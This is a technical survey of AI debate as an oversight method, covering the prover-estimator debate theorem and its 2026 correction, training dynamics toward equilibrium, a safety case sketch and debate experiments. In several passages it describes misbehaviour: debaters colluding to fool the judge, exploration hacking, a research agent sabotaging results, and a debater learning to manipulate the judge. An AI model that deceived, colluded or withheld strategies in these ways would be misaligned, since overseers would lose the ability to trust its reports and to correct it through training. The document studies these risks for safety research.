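Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. If Bob is within $\alpha$ of his best response and Alice's average reward is $v$, soundness alone implies that she answers at least a fraction $\rho^{d+1}(v-\eta-\alpha)$ of the questions correctly. A developer can therefore trust her answers on the whole if her reward is close to $1/\rho^{d+1}$, but not if it is much lower. The developer still has to know that Bob is close to his best response, because Alice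 can also earn a high reward by lying to a weak Bob.

### The correction of July 2026

The main theorem in the paper's first version, from June 2025, was wrong. That version defined stability using *conditional* probabilities, meaning Bob's probability for each subclaim given the answers already drawn for the earlier ones. The July 2026 revision uses marginal probabilities instead. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun worked on the correction.

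The debate about ten intervals and the factor of RSA-2048 shows how conditional probabilities can go wrong. Bob again gives a 10% chance to each of the ten cases where exactly one interval contains the factor. Under the 2025 rules, a random draw settles the answers one by one. Alice then picks a subclaim, and the debate continues with Bob's conditional probability for it.

Suppose she always picks the tenth interval. Nine times in ten, the draw has already placed the factor in an earlier interval, so Bob's conditional probability that the tenth is free of factors is 100%. The true chance is 90%, so Alice says "too high" and gains 0.1 on average. One time in ten, the draw has cleared the first nine intervals, and Bob's probability for the tenth is 0. Alice says "too low" and gains 0.9. Her average gain is

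$$0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18,$$

although she is lying and has no idea where the factor is. Bob can prevent this by giving each interval a 90% chance whatever the earlier draws were. All ten are then free of factors with probability 35%, so he has to open with 35% as well to stay consistent. A lying Alice would then collect about a third of the honest reward on every question, when the theorem promised almost nothing. With marginal probabilities, Bob's estimate for the tenth interval is 90% whatever the draw, and she gains nothing.

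| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stability limits errors in | Conditional probabilities | Marginal probabilities |
| An error in the subclaims | At least halves on the way up | Grows by a factor of up to $\rho\ge1$ |
| Honest Alice's average reward | At least $(1-\varepsilon)/n$ | At least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ |
| Size of Bob's circuit | $O(q2^{2q}nd^2/\eta^2)$ | $O(q2^{3q}nd^2/\eta^2)$ |
| Correct at equilibrium | More than $1-4\varepsilon$ | More than $1-5\varepsilon$ |
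| How to make an argument stable | Majority votes over independent evidence | No general method |

In the first version, the reward gap between always answering correctly and always answering wrongly was of order $1/n$, where $n$ is the length of the question, whether the full argument had $n^2$ leaves or $n^{10}$. In the revision, the gap is about $1/\rho^{d+1}$, so it shrinks with every extra level of the argument. For an argument with $N=q^d$ leaves, $\rho^d$ equals $N^{\log\rho/\log q}$. This is about $N^{0.46}$ if $q$ is 20 and $\rho$ is 4, but it is $N$ for a proof in which every step must hold, because then $\rho=q$.

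To make arguments stable, the first version also assumed that each question for a person had many independent pieces of supporting evidence, and it took majority votes over them at every level. The method comes from John von Neumann's work on building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. If each vote needs five copies of the level below, an argument with four levels needs $5^4=625$ independent pieces of evidence for every question.

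The revision omits this method, and a vote among three true subclaims shows why it no longer works. Suppose Bob's conditional probability for each subclaim is off by at most 10 percentage points, whatever the earlier answers were. The majority is then wrong at most 2.8% of the time, as it would be if errors were independent. If the limit applies only to his marginal probabilities, he can give each of the three pairs of answers a 5% chance of being wrong together. His probability for each subclaim is still off by only 10 points, but the majority is wrong 15% of the time.

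Adding more votes doesn't help, because Bob can choose which subclaims to doubt together. A unanimous majority vote has $\rho$ close to 2 however many subclaims it includes. Suppose a proof has 20 steps that must all hold, and each step is supported by a majority vote over 101 pieces of evidence. Bob can choose one step at random and cast doubt on just over half of its evidence, so the votes raise $\rho$ from 20 to almost 40. The argument now has 101 times as many subclaims, so the debate compares better with an exhaustive check, but honest Alice's guaranteed reward is lower than without the votes.

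### When the evidence fails together

Even in the first version, the method depended on evidence with independent errors, and the paper acknowledged that asking people more questions is not enough to establish this independence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a 2026 post, works out what happens when the errors are not independent. It addresses the June 2025 voting theorem, not the revision.

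Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 10% of the time. With 101 independent pieces, the chance that a majority is wrong is less than one in $10^{20}$. But if they all rely on the same flawed source, they are all wrong together 10% of the time, and so is the majority. Spot checks of individual pieces won't reveal the difference, because each piece has an error rate of 10% in both cases.

Much weaker correlations also matter. If any two pieces have errors with correlation $c$, the average of $m$ pieces is only as precise as the average of

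$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)c}$$

independent ones. This can never exceed $1/c$, so a correlation of 0.01 makes ten billion pieces worth no more than 100. The post then uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its average when we know its variance. With a 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.01, a majority of any number of pieces, however large, can still be wrong about once in 180 questions.

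A blind spot that affects only half the pieces can be worse than one that makes every piece fail, which the post calls the worst case for a given correlation. Half the pieces can fail together 20% of the time without raising any single error rate above 10%, and the vote then fails twice as often as when all the pieces fail together. This factor of 2 equals the $\rho$ of a unanimous majority. Marginal stability already assumes the worst possible clustering of Bob's errors, so the post's calculation doesn't contradict the revised theorem.

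Correlated evidence is still a problem in practice, because the theorem assumes that the agreed rule gives the right answer when all the subclaims are answered correctly. Suppose 40 of 60 papers support a hypothesis because they used the same faulty data set. Alice can truthfully say that most papers support it, but going by the majority of papers is then a bad rule for deciding whether the hypothesis is true. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if the pieces are independent.

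As a partial defence, the post suggests estimating the correlation from an audit of past debates and not relying on a vote if the resulting limit on its error is too high. It concedes that a patient dishonest debater could build up a clean record before exploiting the votes.

### What stability costs

The equilibrium theorem sets $\eta=\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, so the limit on the size of Bob's circuit becomes

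$$O\!\left(\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2\,\rho^{\,2d+2}}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

This can fall below the number of leaves, $q^d$, only if $q$ exceeds $\rho^2$. With $q=20$ and $\rho=4$, this condition holds. Ignoring $n$, $d$, $\varepsilon$ and the constant factor, we need

$$20\times2^{60}\times4^{2d+2}<20^d,$$

which is the same as $1.25^d>3.7\times10^{20}$. This first happens beyond about $d=212$, when the argument has around $10^{276}$ leaves. With $n=1{,}000$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the factor $d^2$ included, it takes about 337 levels. A larger $q$ makes each level count for more but also increases $2^{3q}$, and no choice of $q$ brings the crossing point for $\rho=4$ below about 97 levels.

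These numbers are calculated from an upper bound, and the computation actually needed may be far less. A neural network wouldn't need to write out a probability for every combination of answers, and nobody has shown that Bob needs as many corrections as the construction allows. But the theorem does not establish that prover-estimator debate takes less computation than an exhaustive check for an argument of realistic size.

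The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Chen, Li, Xun and Jonah Brown-Cohen, gets by without the square. Bob doesn't estimate anything:

1. Alice splits the claim and says which subclaims are true. Her answers must imply the answer she gave for the claim.
2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity at her answers. If it is more than $\rho$, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues with Alice's answer to it.
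4. After $d$ levels, a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer was right.

Suppose Alice says that 40 of 60 papers support a hypothesis, when most do not. At least ten of her 40 are then false, so if Bob picks one of the 40 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one. In general, he can find weights $t_i\ge0$ for the subclaims so that every sensitive block has total weight at least 1 and all the weights add up to at most $\rho$. Alice's false answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them changes the verdict. If Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he finds a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho$.

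Over $d$ levels, he catches a lie with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. With $q=20$, $\rho=4$ and $d=5$, this is one in 1,024, so about 4,700 repetitions catch a lie 99% of the time, while the full argument has 3.2 million leaves. In general, sampling needs $O(\rho^d\log n)$ repetitions, so for deep arguments it improves on an exhaustive check whenever $q$ exceeds $\rho$, whereas the limit on the estimator requires $q$ to exceed $\rho^2$. In this example, sampling improves on an exhaustive check after five levels, compared with more than 200 under the limit on the estimator.

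*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. If every level has a fractional block sensitivity of at least $\rho$, then Bob and the judge together must consult the human-judgement oracle at least $0.98\,\rho^d$ times to be right 99% of the time, which is about 1,000 times in the example. The proof assumes that each leaf has a different question. The bound counts Bob's own predictions of human answers as well as the questions that people actually answer, so it limits how much work the debaters can save, but a real person might still have to answer far fewer questions.

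For a proof in which every step must hold, $\rho^d$ equals $q^d$, so neither protocol guarantees anything better than a random search through all the leaves. This was the original difficulty with recursive debate.

### Whether fragile arguments matter

Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, was impressed by the technical work on prover-estimator debate. But in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she wrote that the work shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also called the paper's title, which includes the phrase "avoiding obfuscation", a bit misleading. Irving agreed with her comment.

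Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, asked Barnes why she thought so. Pfau suggested that most people who knew about the problem should learn a lot from the result, unless they had already realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Barnes replied that she had always seen it that way. She said the hard part is accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and she didn't think the new protocol did this for the examples in her 2020 post.

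Barnes's example of RSA-2048 supports her. The honest argument that the number is composite relies on a calculation of about 2,000 steps, all of which must be right. Alice can halve it 11 times, with $\rho=2$ at each level. The revised theorem covers this argument, but it guarantees Alice a reward of only $1/2^{12}$, or about 0.0002. Barnes pointed out that the 2025 definition, which required errors to shrink at each level, ruled out such arguments altogether. The correction therefore admits more honest arguments, but the guaranteed reward may be too small to train on.

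*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* defends the restriction as natural, because people should distrust an argument anyway if it relies on fuzzy human judgements at every step and changing one of them would overturn it. This is convincing for a literature review, where researchers routinely drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion survives. It is less convincing for software, where a single vulnerable line can let an attacker in no matter how good the rest of the code is.

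Barnes saw two ways debate might still work. First, obfuscated arguments may rarely come up in practice. She thought it plausible that her recipe for building them fails under fairly weak assumptions about how debaters' knowledge is organised. Second, debaters may usually have a compact and stable argument for what they know, and the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. In a counterexample she credited to Christiano, a model has learned to translate between two languages without seeing any translated text. It may know what a word means but have no short argument for it. Barnes added that extra evidence makes an argument more stable but less compact.

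She also hopes for a protocol that can detect when debaters would easily find a flaw if there were one, as in the proof behind the primality test but not in the argument about intervals. Such a protocol would let people trust some long and fragile arguments, which no limit on $\rho$ can do.

Nobody knows how often honest arguments are stable in practice. Pfau proposed measuring this with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where the debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could present another correct proof, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

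## From the existence of an equilibrium to training that reaches it

The theorem about prover-estimator debate applies to debaters that have reached an approximate equilibrium. Real debaters start as language models that have never debated, and training changes their weights in many small steps. The theorem covers them only if training brings them to such an equilibrium.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

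A zero-sum game can have many Nash equilibria, but all of them give Alice the same average payoff, which is the value of the game. Whether an equilibrium also determines her answers depends on the rules. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the debaters can do best by answering that a safe bridge is probably unsafe. In prover-estimator debate, Alice answers a fraction of more than $1-5\varepsilon$ of the questions correctly if she has stable arguments and both debaters play close enough to their best.

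This guarantee covers Alice's answers but not the rest of the debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) at Google DeepMind in which Alice solves a problem, Bob criticises her solution and a language model judges. After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer. Bob's job is to attack that answer as hard as he can whether or not it is right, so the protocol can be working as intended even when he lies.

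The guarantee also holds only on average over the training questions. If none of them are about tax law, two strategies that differ only on that subject earn the same reward, so an equilibrium doesn't limit what Alice says about it.

Debaters at an equilibrium are still trying to win. Alice tells the truth because Bob would object to a lie and she would do worse. If he stopped objecting, she might do better by lying. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, debate gives an accurate signal even in theory only if both systems try as hard as they can to win. Two models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. The hope is to start with models that don't collude and train them in a way that keeps collusion from developing.

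### Why gradient steps can miss it

Suppose Alice hides a false step in one half of her argument, and Bob has time to check only one half. She hides it in the first half with probability $\tfrac12+x$, and he checks the first half with probability $\tfrac12+y$. He then finds the false step with probability

$$\left(\tfrac12+x\right)\left(\tfrac12+y\right)+\left(\tfrac12-x\right)\left(\tfrac12-y\right)=\tfrac12+2xy.$$

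Alice wants $f(x,y)=xy$ to be small and Bob wants it to be large. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$, where each in effect tosses a fair coin.

Gradient training moves each player a little in the direction that currently improves its own payoff. The slope of $xy$ is $y$ in the $x$ direction and $x$ in the $y$ direction. If both players take a step of size 0.1 at the same time, the new values are $x-0.1y$ and $y+0.1x$. Their squared distance from the equilibrium is

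$$(x-0.1y)^2+(y+0.1x)^2=1.01\,(x^2+y^2).$$

Every step therefore multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005. After 1,000 steps the distance has grown about 145-fold. If Alice starts by hiding the false step in the first half 50.1% of the time and Bob starts with a fair coin, their probabilities by then swing between roughly 35% and 65%. About 250 steps later they swing between nearly 0% and nearly 100%.

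The players circle because each responds to what the other was just doing. Bob shifts towards the half that Alice favours, she moves away from it, and he follows. Smaller steps only slow the outward drift. With steps of size 0.01, their distance from the equilibrium still grows by 5% in 1,000 steps. Taking turns doesn't bring them to the equilibrium either. If Bob responds to Alice's new value instead of her old one, the quantity $x^2+y^2-0.1xy$ stays constant, so they circle forever at about the same distance.

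A small penalty for extreme strategies can change this. Subtracting $0.05x^2$ from Alice's payoff and $0.05y^2$ from Bob's reduces the distance to about 0.7% of its starting value in 1,000 steps. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (Flokas, 2021) proves a result of this kind for games where each player's parameters pass through a smooth function before they affect the payoff. Gradient steps may fail to reach any equilibrium when the game lacks strict convexity, as $xy$ does, and the equilibrium they reach with a standard penalty is that of a slightly different game.

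Developers of language models often add a similar penalty to keep the trained model close to the original, and this can move the equilibrium. If the penalty pulled Alice towards an old habit of hiding the false step in the first half 90% of the time, the players would settle at about $x=0.004$ and $y=0.04$, so Bob would check the first half 54% of the time.

### Averaged and final strategies

Over a full circle, Alice uses each half about equally often. Her average strategy is close to the equilibrium even though most of her individual strategies are not. In any finite zero-sum game, the players' average strategies are close to an equilibrium if both players have low *regret*. A player's regret after $T$ rounds is how much more it would have earned with the best fixed strategy, given what the opponent did.

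Let $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ be the players' average strategies, and let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be their regrets. When we add the two regrets, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel, and

$$\max_A u(A,\bar B)-\min_B u(\bar A,B)=\frac{R_A+R_B}{T}.$$

The left-hand side is the *exploitability gap*, which *The Harder Path* (2026) uses to measure how far a pair of strategies is from a Nash equilibrium. The gap is zero only at an equilibrium. If each player's regret averages 0.01 per round, neither can gain more than 0.02 by switching from its average strategy.

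A developer usually deploys the final model, though, and the formula doesn't limit how far that model is from an equilibrium. Averaging the weights of many versions doesn't average their behaviour, so to use the average strategy, the developer would have to store past versions and pick one at random for each question. Suppose one of 20 stored versions always lies and the others never do. The mixture is honest 95% of the time, but a developer who stopped training at the lying version would deploy a model that always lies.

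Theorists have therefore looked for methods whose latest strategies converge as well. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general way to turn average-iterate results into last-iterate ones for a large family of games, including two-player zero-sum games. The players play the running averages themselves, so the latest strategy is already an average. *The Harder Path* distinguishes the goal of having both players near their best in each round as learning goes on from the weaker goal of being able to output a good strategy. The weaker goal is enough for a developer who finishes training before deployment, but one who keeps training the deployed model needs the stronger goal because users interact with every version.

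Work on the version closest to debate is recent. In *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026), the players don't know the payoffs in advance. After each round they learn only their own payoff and the opponent's move, much as a debater sees the verdict and the other side's statements. But these are matrix games, in which a table lists the payoff for every pair of moves.

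### From tables to neural networks

In a matrix game, a player's payoff changes linearly with the probability of a move. The payoff of a neural network can rise, fall and rise again as its weights change, so training may end at a *local equilibrium*, where neither player can gain by a small change. Suppose Bob wins 60% of debates with quick objections that sound plausible. He could win 90% by checking every calculation, but he would win only 50% while he is still bad at checking. Each small step towards checking lowers his reward, so gradient training keeps him making quick objections.

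Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, give conditions under which two networks reach a true Nash equilibrium. These cover the networks' starting weights, their width, and how the players alternate updates. The underlying game must also have a simple convex structure, even though it is not convex in the networks' weights. To their knowledge, this is the first such guarantee for two-layer networks. Large language models have dozens of layers, and a debate judged by a person or another model may not have this underlying structure.

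Some failures come from the training method rather than the game. One common method, GRPO, samples a group of responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that this can teach a model nothing when it plays both sides of a symmetric zero-sum game. If the developer scores each response once in each role and puts all the scores into one group, a response that earns 1 in the first role earns −1 in the second. The group's average is then always 0, and the effects of the two scores on the model cancel out. Developers can avoid this by training a separate copy of the model for each role.

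### Games with more moves than anyone could list

A debater's possible moves are all the texts it could write. If a statement takes 1,000 bits, or about 20 words, the debater has $N=2^{1000}$ possible moves. Standard methods for keeping regret low do some computation for every move, which is impossible with this many. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asks what players could achieve with an oracle that finds good moves for them.

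The simplest oracle returns the move that would have earned the most against all the opponent's past moves, but this isn't enough. In the hiding game, if Bob always checked the half that Alice had used more often, she could predict his choice and put the next false step in the other half every time. In general, players who rely on this oracle and compute efficiently may have total regret of order $\sqrt N$, about $10^{150}$ for statements of 1,000 bits.

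A *smooth* oracle adds a random amount to each move's past total before it picks the best. When two moves have similar records, the opponent can no longer predict which one the player will choose. With one call to this oracle per round, an older method called Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader achieves an expected regret of

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{T\ln N}\right).$$

The regret bound depends on the number of moves only through its logarithm, which is about 693. If we ignore the constant factor, the average regret falls to 0.01 after about seven million rounds. Since debate is a zero-sum game, the players' average strategies are then close to a Nash equilibrium. Chen and colleagues also give a new algorithm that controls *internal regret*, which is how much a player could have gained by replacing one move with another every time it played that move. Controlling internal regret matters mainly in games that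 aren't zero-sum, and the algorithm takes many more calls per round.

The analysis counts each oracle call as one unit of time, however hard the question. In the debate about RSA-2048, an oracle that always found Bob's best reply could factor the number. The result shows that an enormous number of possible statements does not by itself prevent players from approaching an equilibrium. But it assumes away the difficulty of finding a good reply, which is what makes obfuscated arguments a problem. Training a language model by gradient steps also doesn't provide such an oracle.

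Chen and colleagues tested the idea of adding noise on GPT-3.5, without training it. Two copies of the model debated 100 reading-comprehension questions, and a third copy judged. They added noise to the judge's scores before showing them to the debaters, made the debaters choose their words more randomly, or did both. Doing both raised the share of correct verdicts, with a one-sided $p$-value of 0.045. This is weak evidence because they tried three variants on only 100 questions. An experiment without training also cannot show whether training converges.

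### Training a leader and a follower

In the equilibrium theorem for prover-estimator debate, Alice commits first and Bob responds. The hiding game shows why it can help to train the players in that order. Suppose Alice starts at $x=0.4$, so she hides the false step in the first half 90% of the time. Before each of her updates, Bob trains until he finds his best reply, which is to check the first half every time ($y=0.5$). Alice's update then lowers $x$ by 0.05. After eight updates she reaches 0, and then stays within 0.05 of it.

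Alice now stays close to her equilibrium strategy, which she didn't do when both players moved at the same time. But Bob keeps jumping between always checking the first half and always checking the second. This may not matter if the developer needs only Alice after training. If Bob will keep checking Alice after she is deployed, he must keep learning too, because his last strategy works only against her last one.

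In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) study leader-follower training in which one network proves claims to a weaker one. They show that a pair of strategies is a valid proof system exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier leads. The verifier must commit first because it has to withstand every possible prover. The verifier also leads in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), which is about making models' solutions easier to check. In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, leads instead, because the proof constructs the estimator, Bob, for one particular Alice.

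The payoffs in Hammond and Adam-Day's theorem depend on the worst case. A verifier that the prover always fools on one input in a million has an excellent average but a poor worst case. Training on a sample of inputs normally improves the average. Hammond and Adam-Day show that this is enough for the worst case only under extra conditions on how closely the sample resembles the other inputs and how evenly the network performs. Alternatively, a third network can search for inputs on which the verifier fails.

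Hammond and Adam-Day describe a method for finding the equilibrium in which the follower learns much faster than the leader, and the leader's update includes a correction for how the follower will react. Under suitable conditions, the pair converges with high probability to the neighbourhood of a *local* Stackelberg equilibrium. But the correction depends on the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for each of the follower's weights, which means $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion weights. An approximation called LOLA takes less computation but may fail to converge, and a blend of LOLA with another method converges only locally. Hammond and Adam-Day didn't use these methods in their experiments.

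In a zero-sum game with smooth payoffs, the correction is zero when the follower is at a best reply that it can't improve in any direction, because a small change in the follower's strategy then has no first-order effect on either player's payoff. In that case, the leader can take an ordinary gradient step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend a simple schedule of this kind, with several updates to Bob for every update to Alice. Each of her updates should then come from debates in which he is close to his best reply. For this to happen, gradient training has to find such a reply within those few updates, but the theorem proves only that one exists. Alice's updates must also be small enough that Bob's reply is still nearly the best one after each of them.

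It is also hard to check how close Bob is to his best average reward. In the earlier example with $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, each debater had to be within 0.00004 of its best. If rewards typically vary by 0.1 from one debate to the next, measuring an average that precisely takes about 6.5 million debates. Even then, the developer knows only how well the current Bob does, not whether another Bob would do better. Guan and Hou tried a version of the schedule on small language models, with five estimator updates for each prover update, and neither the estimator nor the prover learned reliably.

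Other researchers have used leader-follower training for simpler games with language models. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the leader writes a response and the follower then writes a better one. The game has exactly one Stackelberg equilibrium under standard conditions. In *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, the follower is a worst-case distortion of the human preference data, and the leader learns to do well despite it. The method needs only 2,000 human-labelled comparisons, about a thirtieth of the usual number. Both games reward what people prefer, so their equilibria favour correct answers only where people prefer them.

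A developer can also test a debate game before training on it. The post *debate with self play best of n optimization* samples several solutions to each question and several critiques of each solution, and has the judge score every pair. With 8 solutions and 4 critiques of each, there are only 32 scores, so a developer can find the most damaging critique of each solution, and then the solution that scores highest against its most damaging critique, without any gradient steps. If the winning solutions aren't more accurate than the rest, training on the same game is unlikely to help. The post describes passing this test as necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning to work.

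### A safety case that depends on training

Buhl and colleagues work out what a developer would have to show about training before relying on debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. The main danger Buhl and colleagues examine is sabotage, such as inventing results in the paper.

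One of the four claims in Buhl and colleagues' argument is that a system at equilibrium rarely errs. The developer has no answer key to test this with, so they compare debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a judge decide every branch. The developer must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true. The procedure could still give wrong answers, because a judge who sees each branch separately wouldn't notice if a debater changed the meaning of a word between branches. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate does not.

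The claim that errors stay rare after deployment depends on continued training. Debaters argue about the agent's answers and actions as it works, and the developer regularly retrains the models on the results. The finished paper also goes through several separate debates, and the company uses it only if it passes all of them.

Whether the remaining errors could add up to a disaster depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But an agent that behaved perfectly in 99 runs could make 100 errors in the next one and still have the same average. A low average error rate is therefore not enough unless something also stops errors from clustering, which is why Buhl and colleagues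 want the developer to reset the data centre and prevent coordination between runs.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. In those industries, a safety case guides decisions about hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment safety cases mostly justify a system that is already built. The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, because the sketch covers the design of training and the data centre. The sketch also acknowledges that its argument is not strong with current techniques.

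The claim that training has reached an equilibrium has three parts:

| What must be true | Evidence that the sketch proposes | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computation can be at a global equilibrium | A proof about the protocol | The proof may require stable arguments |
| Training has reached a local equilibrium | Rewards have stopped improving, and the outputs look reasonable | Rewards can also level off elsewhere |
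| The local equilibrium is an approximate global one | Fast algorithms for games small enough to write as a table, and evidence that the models have explored enough | Debate is not such a game, and nobody knows how to get the second kind of evidence reliably |

The hiding game illustrates the weakness in the second row. While Alice's and Bob's strategies cycle, Bob finds the false step half the time on average, just as he would at the equilibrium. A developer who looked only at average rewards would see no change and might conclude that training had converged.

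### Strategies that a model never tries

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that occurs during training. Suppose that in each debate, Bob has a one in a million chance of using a rebuttal that would expose one of Alice's lies. There is a 90% chance that he never uses it in 100,000 debates. His reward stops improving, and Alice keeps lying successfully, even though Bob has a better strategy available.

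A model could also avoid such a strategy on purpose, which Buhl and colleagues call *exploration hacking*. For example, Bob might know a good counterargument but not want people to learn about it, so he never uses it and training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues suspect this is the main reason training might settle at the wrong equilibrium, but call that mostly a hunch. Training might instead get stuck for ordinary reasons. A very capable model might also deliberately steer its own weight changes, but they consider this beyond the slightly superhuman system they have in mind.

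The sketch therefore requires *exploration guarantees*, meaning evidence that the models are not missing out on much reward by leaving strategies untried. Developers could sample many critiques from a weaker model they trust. If the best of 1,000 such critiques defeats an answer that the trained Bob always fails to refute, Bob has not explored enough. This test gives only a lower bound on how well Bob could perform, since the weaker model may also miss the strongest rebuttals. Developers could also train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. Researchers could look inside the network for signs that some untried data would change it substantially, or deliberately build models that avoid exploring and test which countermeasures work.

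Another test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward falls sharply, Bob had not yet found his best reply. If it hardly changes, Buhl and colleagues count this as evidence against exploration hacking. But if Bob was already avoiding a certain rebuttal, he could keep avoiding it during the extra training, so the test is more convincing if Alice's new opponent starts from a different model.

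Buhl and colleagues prefer this problem to the broader one of detecting whether a model is scheming, because it is more clearly defined. A developer needs to know only whether the model could have earned more reward, not what it was trying to achieve. They still describe the lack of exploration guarantees as a major gap. Better exploration helps only if the reward is accurate, since a debater that tries more strategies will find more ways to fool a weak judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton had to limit the length of Bob's visible criticism because Bob learned to manipulate the judge in preliminary runs without a limit, and Alice's accuracy collapsed.

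## What experiments with trained debaters show

Whether trained debaters come near an honest equilibrium is a question for experiments, and a high score for the judge doesn't settle it. If the judge picks the right answer in 80% of debates between two weak debaters, stronger debaters might push that figure up or down. Evidence that training has come close to an equilibrium where honesty wins would have three parts:

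1. The honest side wins more often as both debaters improve.
2. A new opponent cannot exploit the trained debaters. To test this, researchers would freeze one debater and train a fresh opponent to beat it.
3. Both results hold on questions where obfuscation is possible, so that a dishonest debater could hide a flaw that neither side can find.

In many experiments, both debaters are copies of the same model, and the researchers assign one the right answer to defend and the other a wrong answer. The judge's accuracy therefore equals the honest debater's win rate.

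### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The first experiment, in the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues, involved no trained debaters. It used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Both debaters see an image that the judge cannot see. Each names a digit, and they take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge has seen six, or four in a second version. The judge is a neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels, and it stays fixed during the debates. The debater whose digit the judge scores higher wins.

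| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins when the liar may change its story | Honest side wins when the liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column describes the game as Irving and colleagues intended it. They tested all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. In the middle column, the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, so it can steer the judge towards whichever one the revealed pixels resemble. Committing to one lie in advance, as in the last column, removes most of that freedom.

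The debaters chose pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in Go programs. Before each move, the search played out 10,000 possible continuations, and the judge network evaluated the final set of pixels in each. The search favored pixels that had led to wins or that it had rarely tried. The debater then revealed the pixel that the search had tried most often.

This setting is easy in several ways. The debaters can look up how the judge will react, whereas real debaters have to predict a person's reaction. The game lasts at most six moves, the debaters know the right answer, and they cannot misreport a pixel. The lies that succeeded relied on a rule that let debaters reveal only pixels with ink on them. It was easy to convince the judge that a 5 was an 8, for example, because the honest debater could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

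The experiment showed that honest play has an advantage in one small game when both debaters search strongly. Irving and colleagues did not vary the debaters' strength. The game also had no subclaims, so debaters could not hide a flaw in one.

### Hidden stories

Most later experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories of several thousand words. Only the debaters can read the story, not the judge, and this difference stands in for the gap in ability between a future AI system and a person. The usual baseline is *consultancy*, where a single adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

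In early trials with human debaters and judges, which allowed only one or two turns, debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) then found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when skilled people debated at greater length and the judge could take part. They found no such benefit with GPT-4 as the debater.

Language models did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, and a tool marked which of their quotations came from the story. The researchers had each debater write 16 versions of an argument and used another model to pick the one most likely to persuade a judge, but they did not train the debaters.

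| What the judge had | Model as judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed most of the gap. Human judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right.

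Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament among 20 debaters of different strengths, which bears directly on the first test. They gave each debater one Elo rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

$$\Pr[\text{1 beats 2}]=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

Debaters had higher ratings when they defended right answers, and this lead grew as they became more persuasive overall. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. With consultants, however, the judge became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

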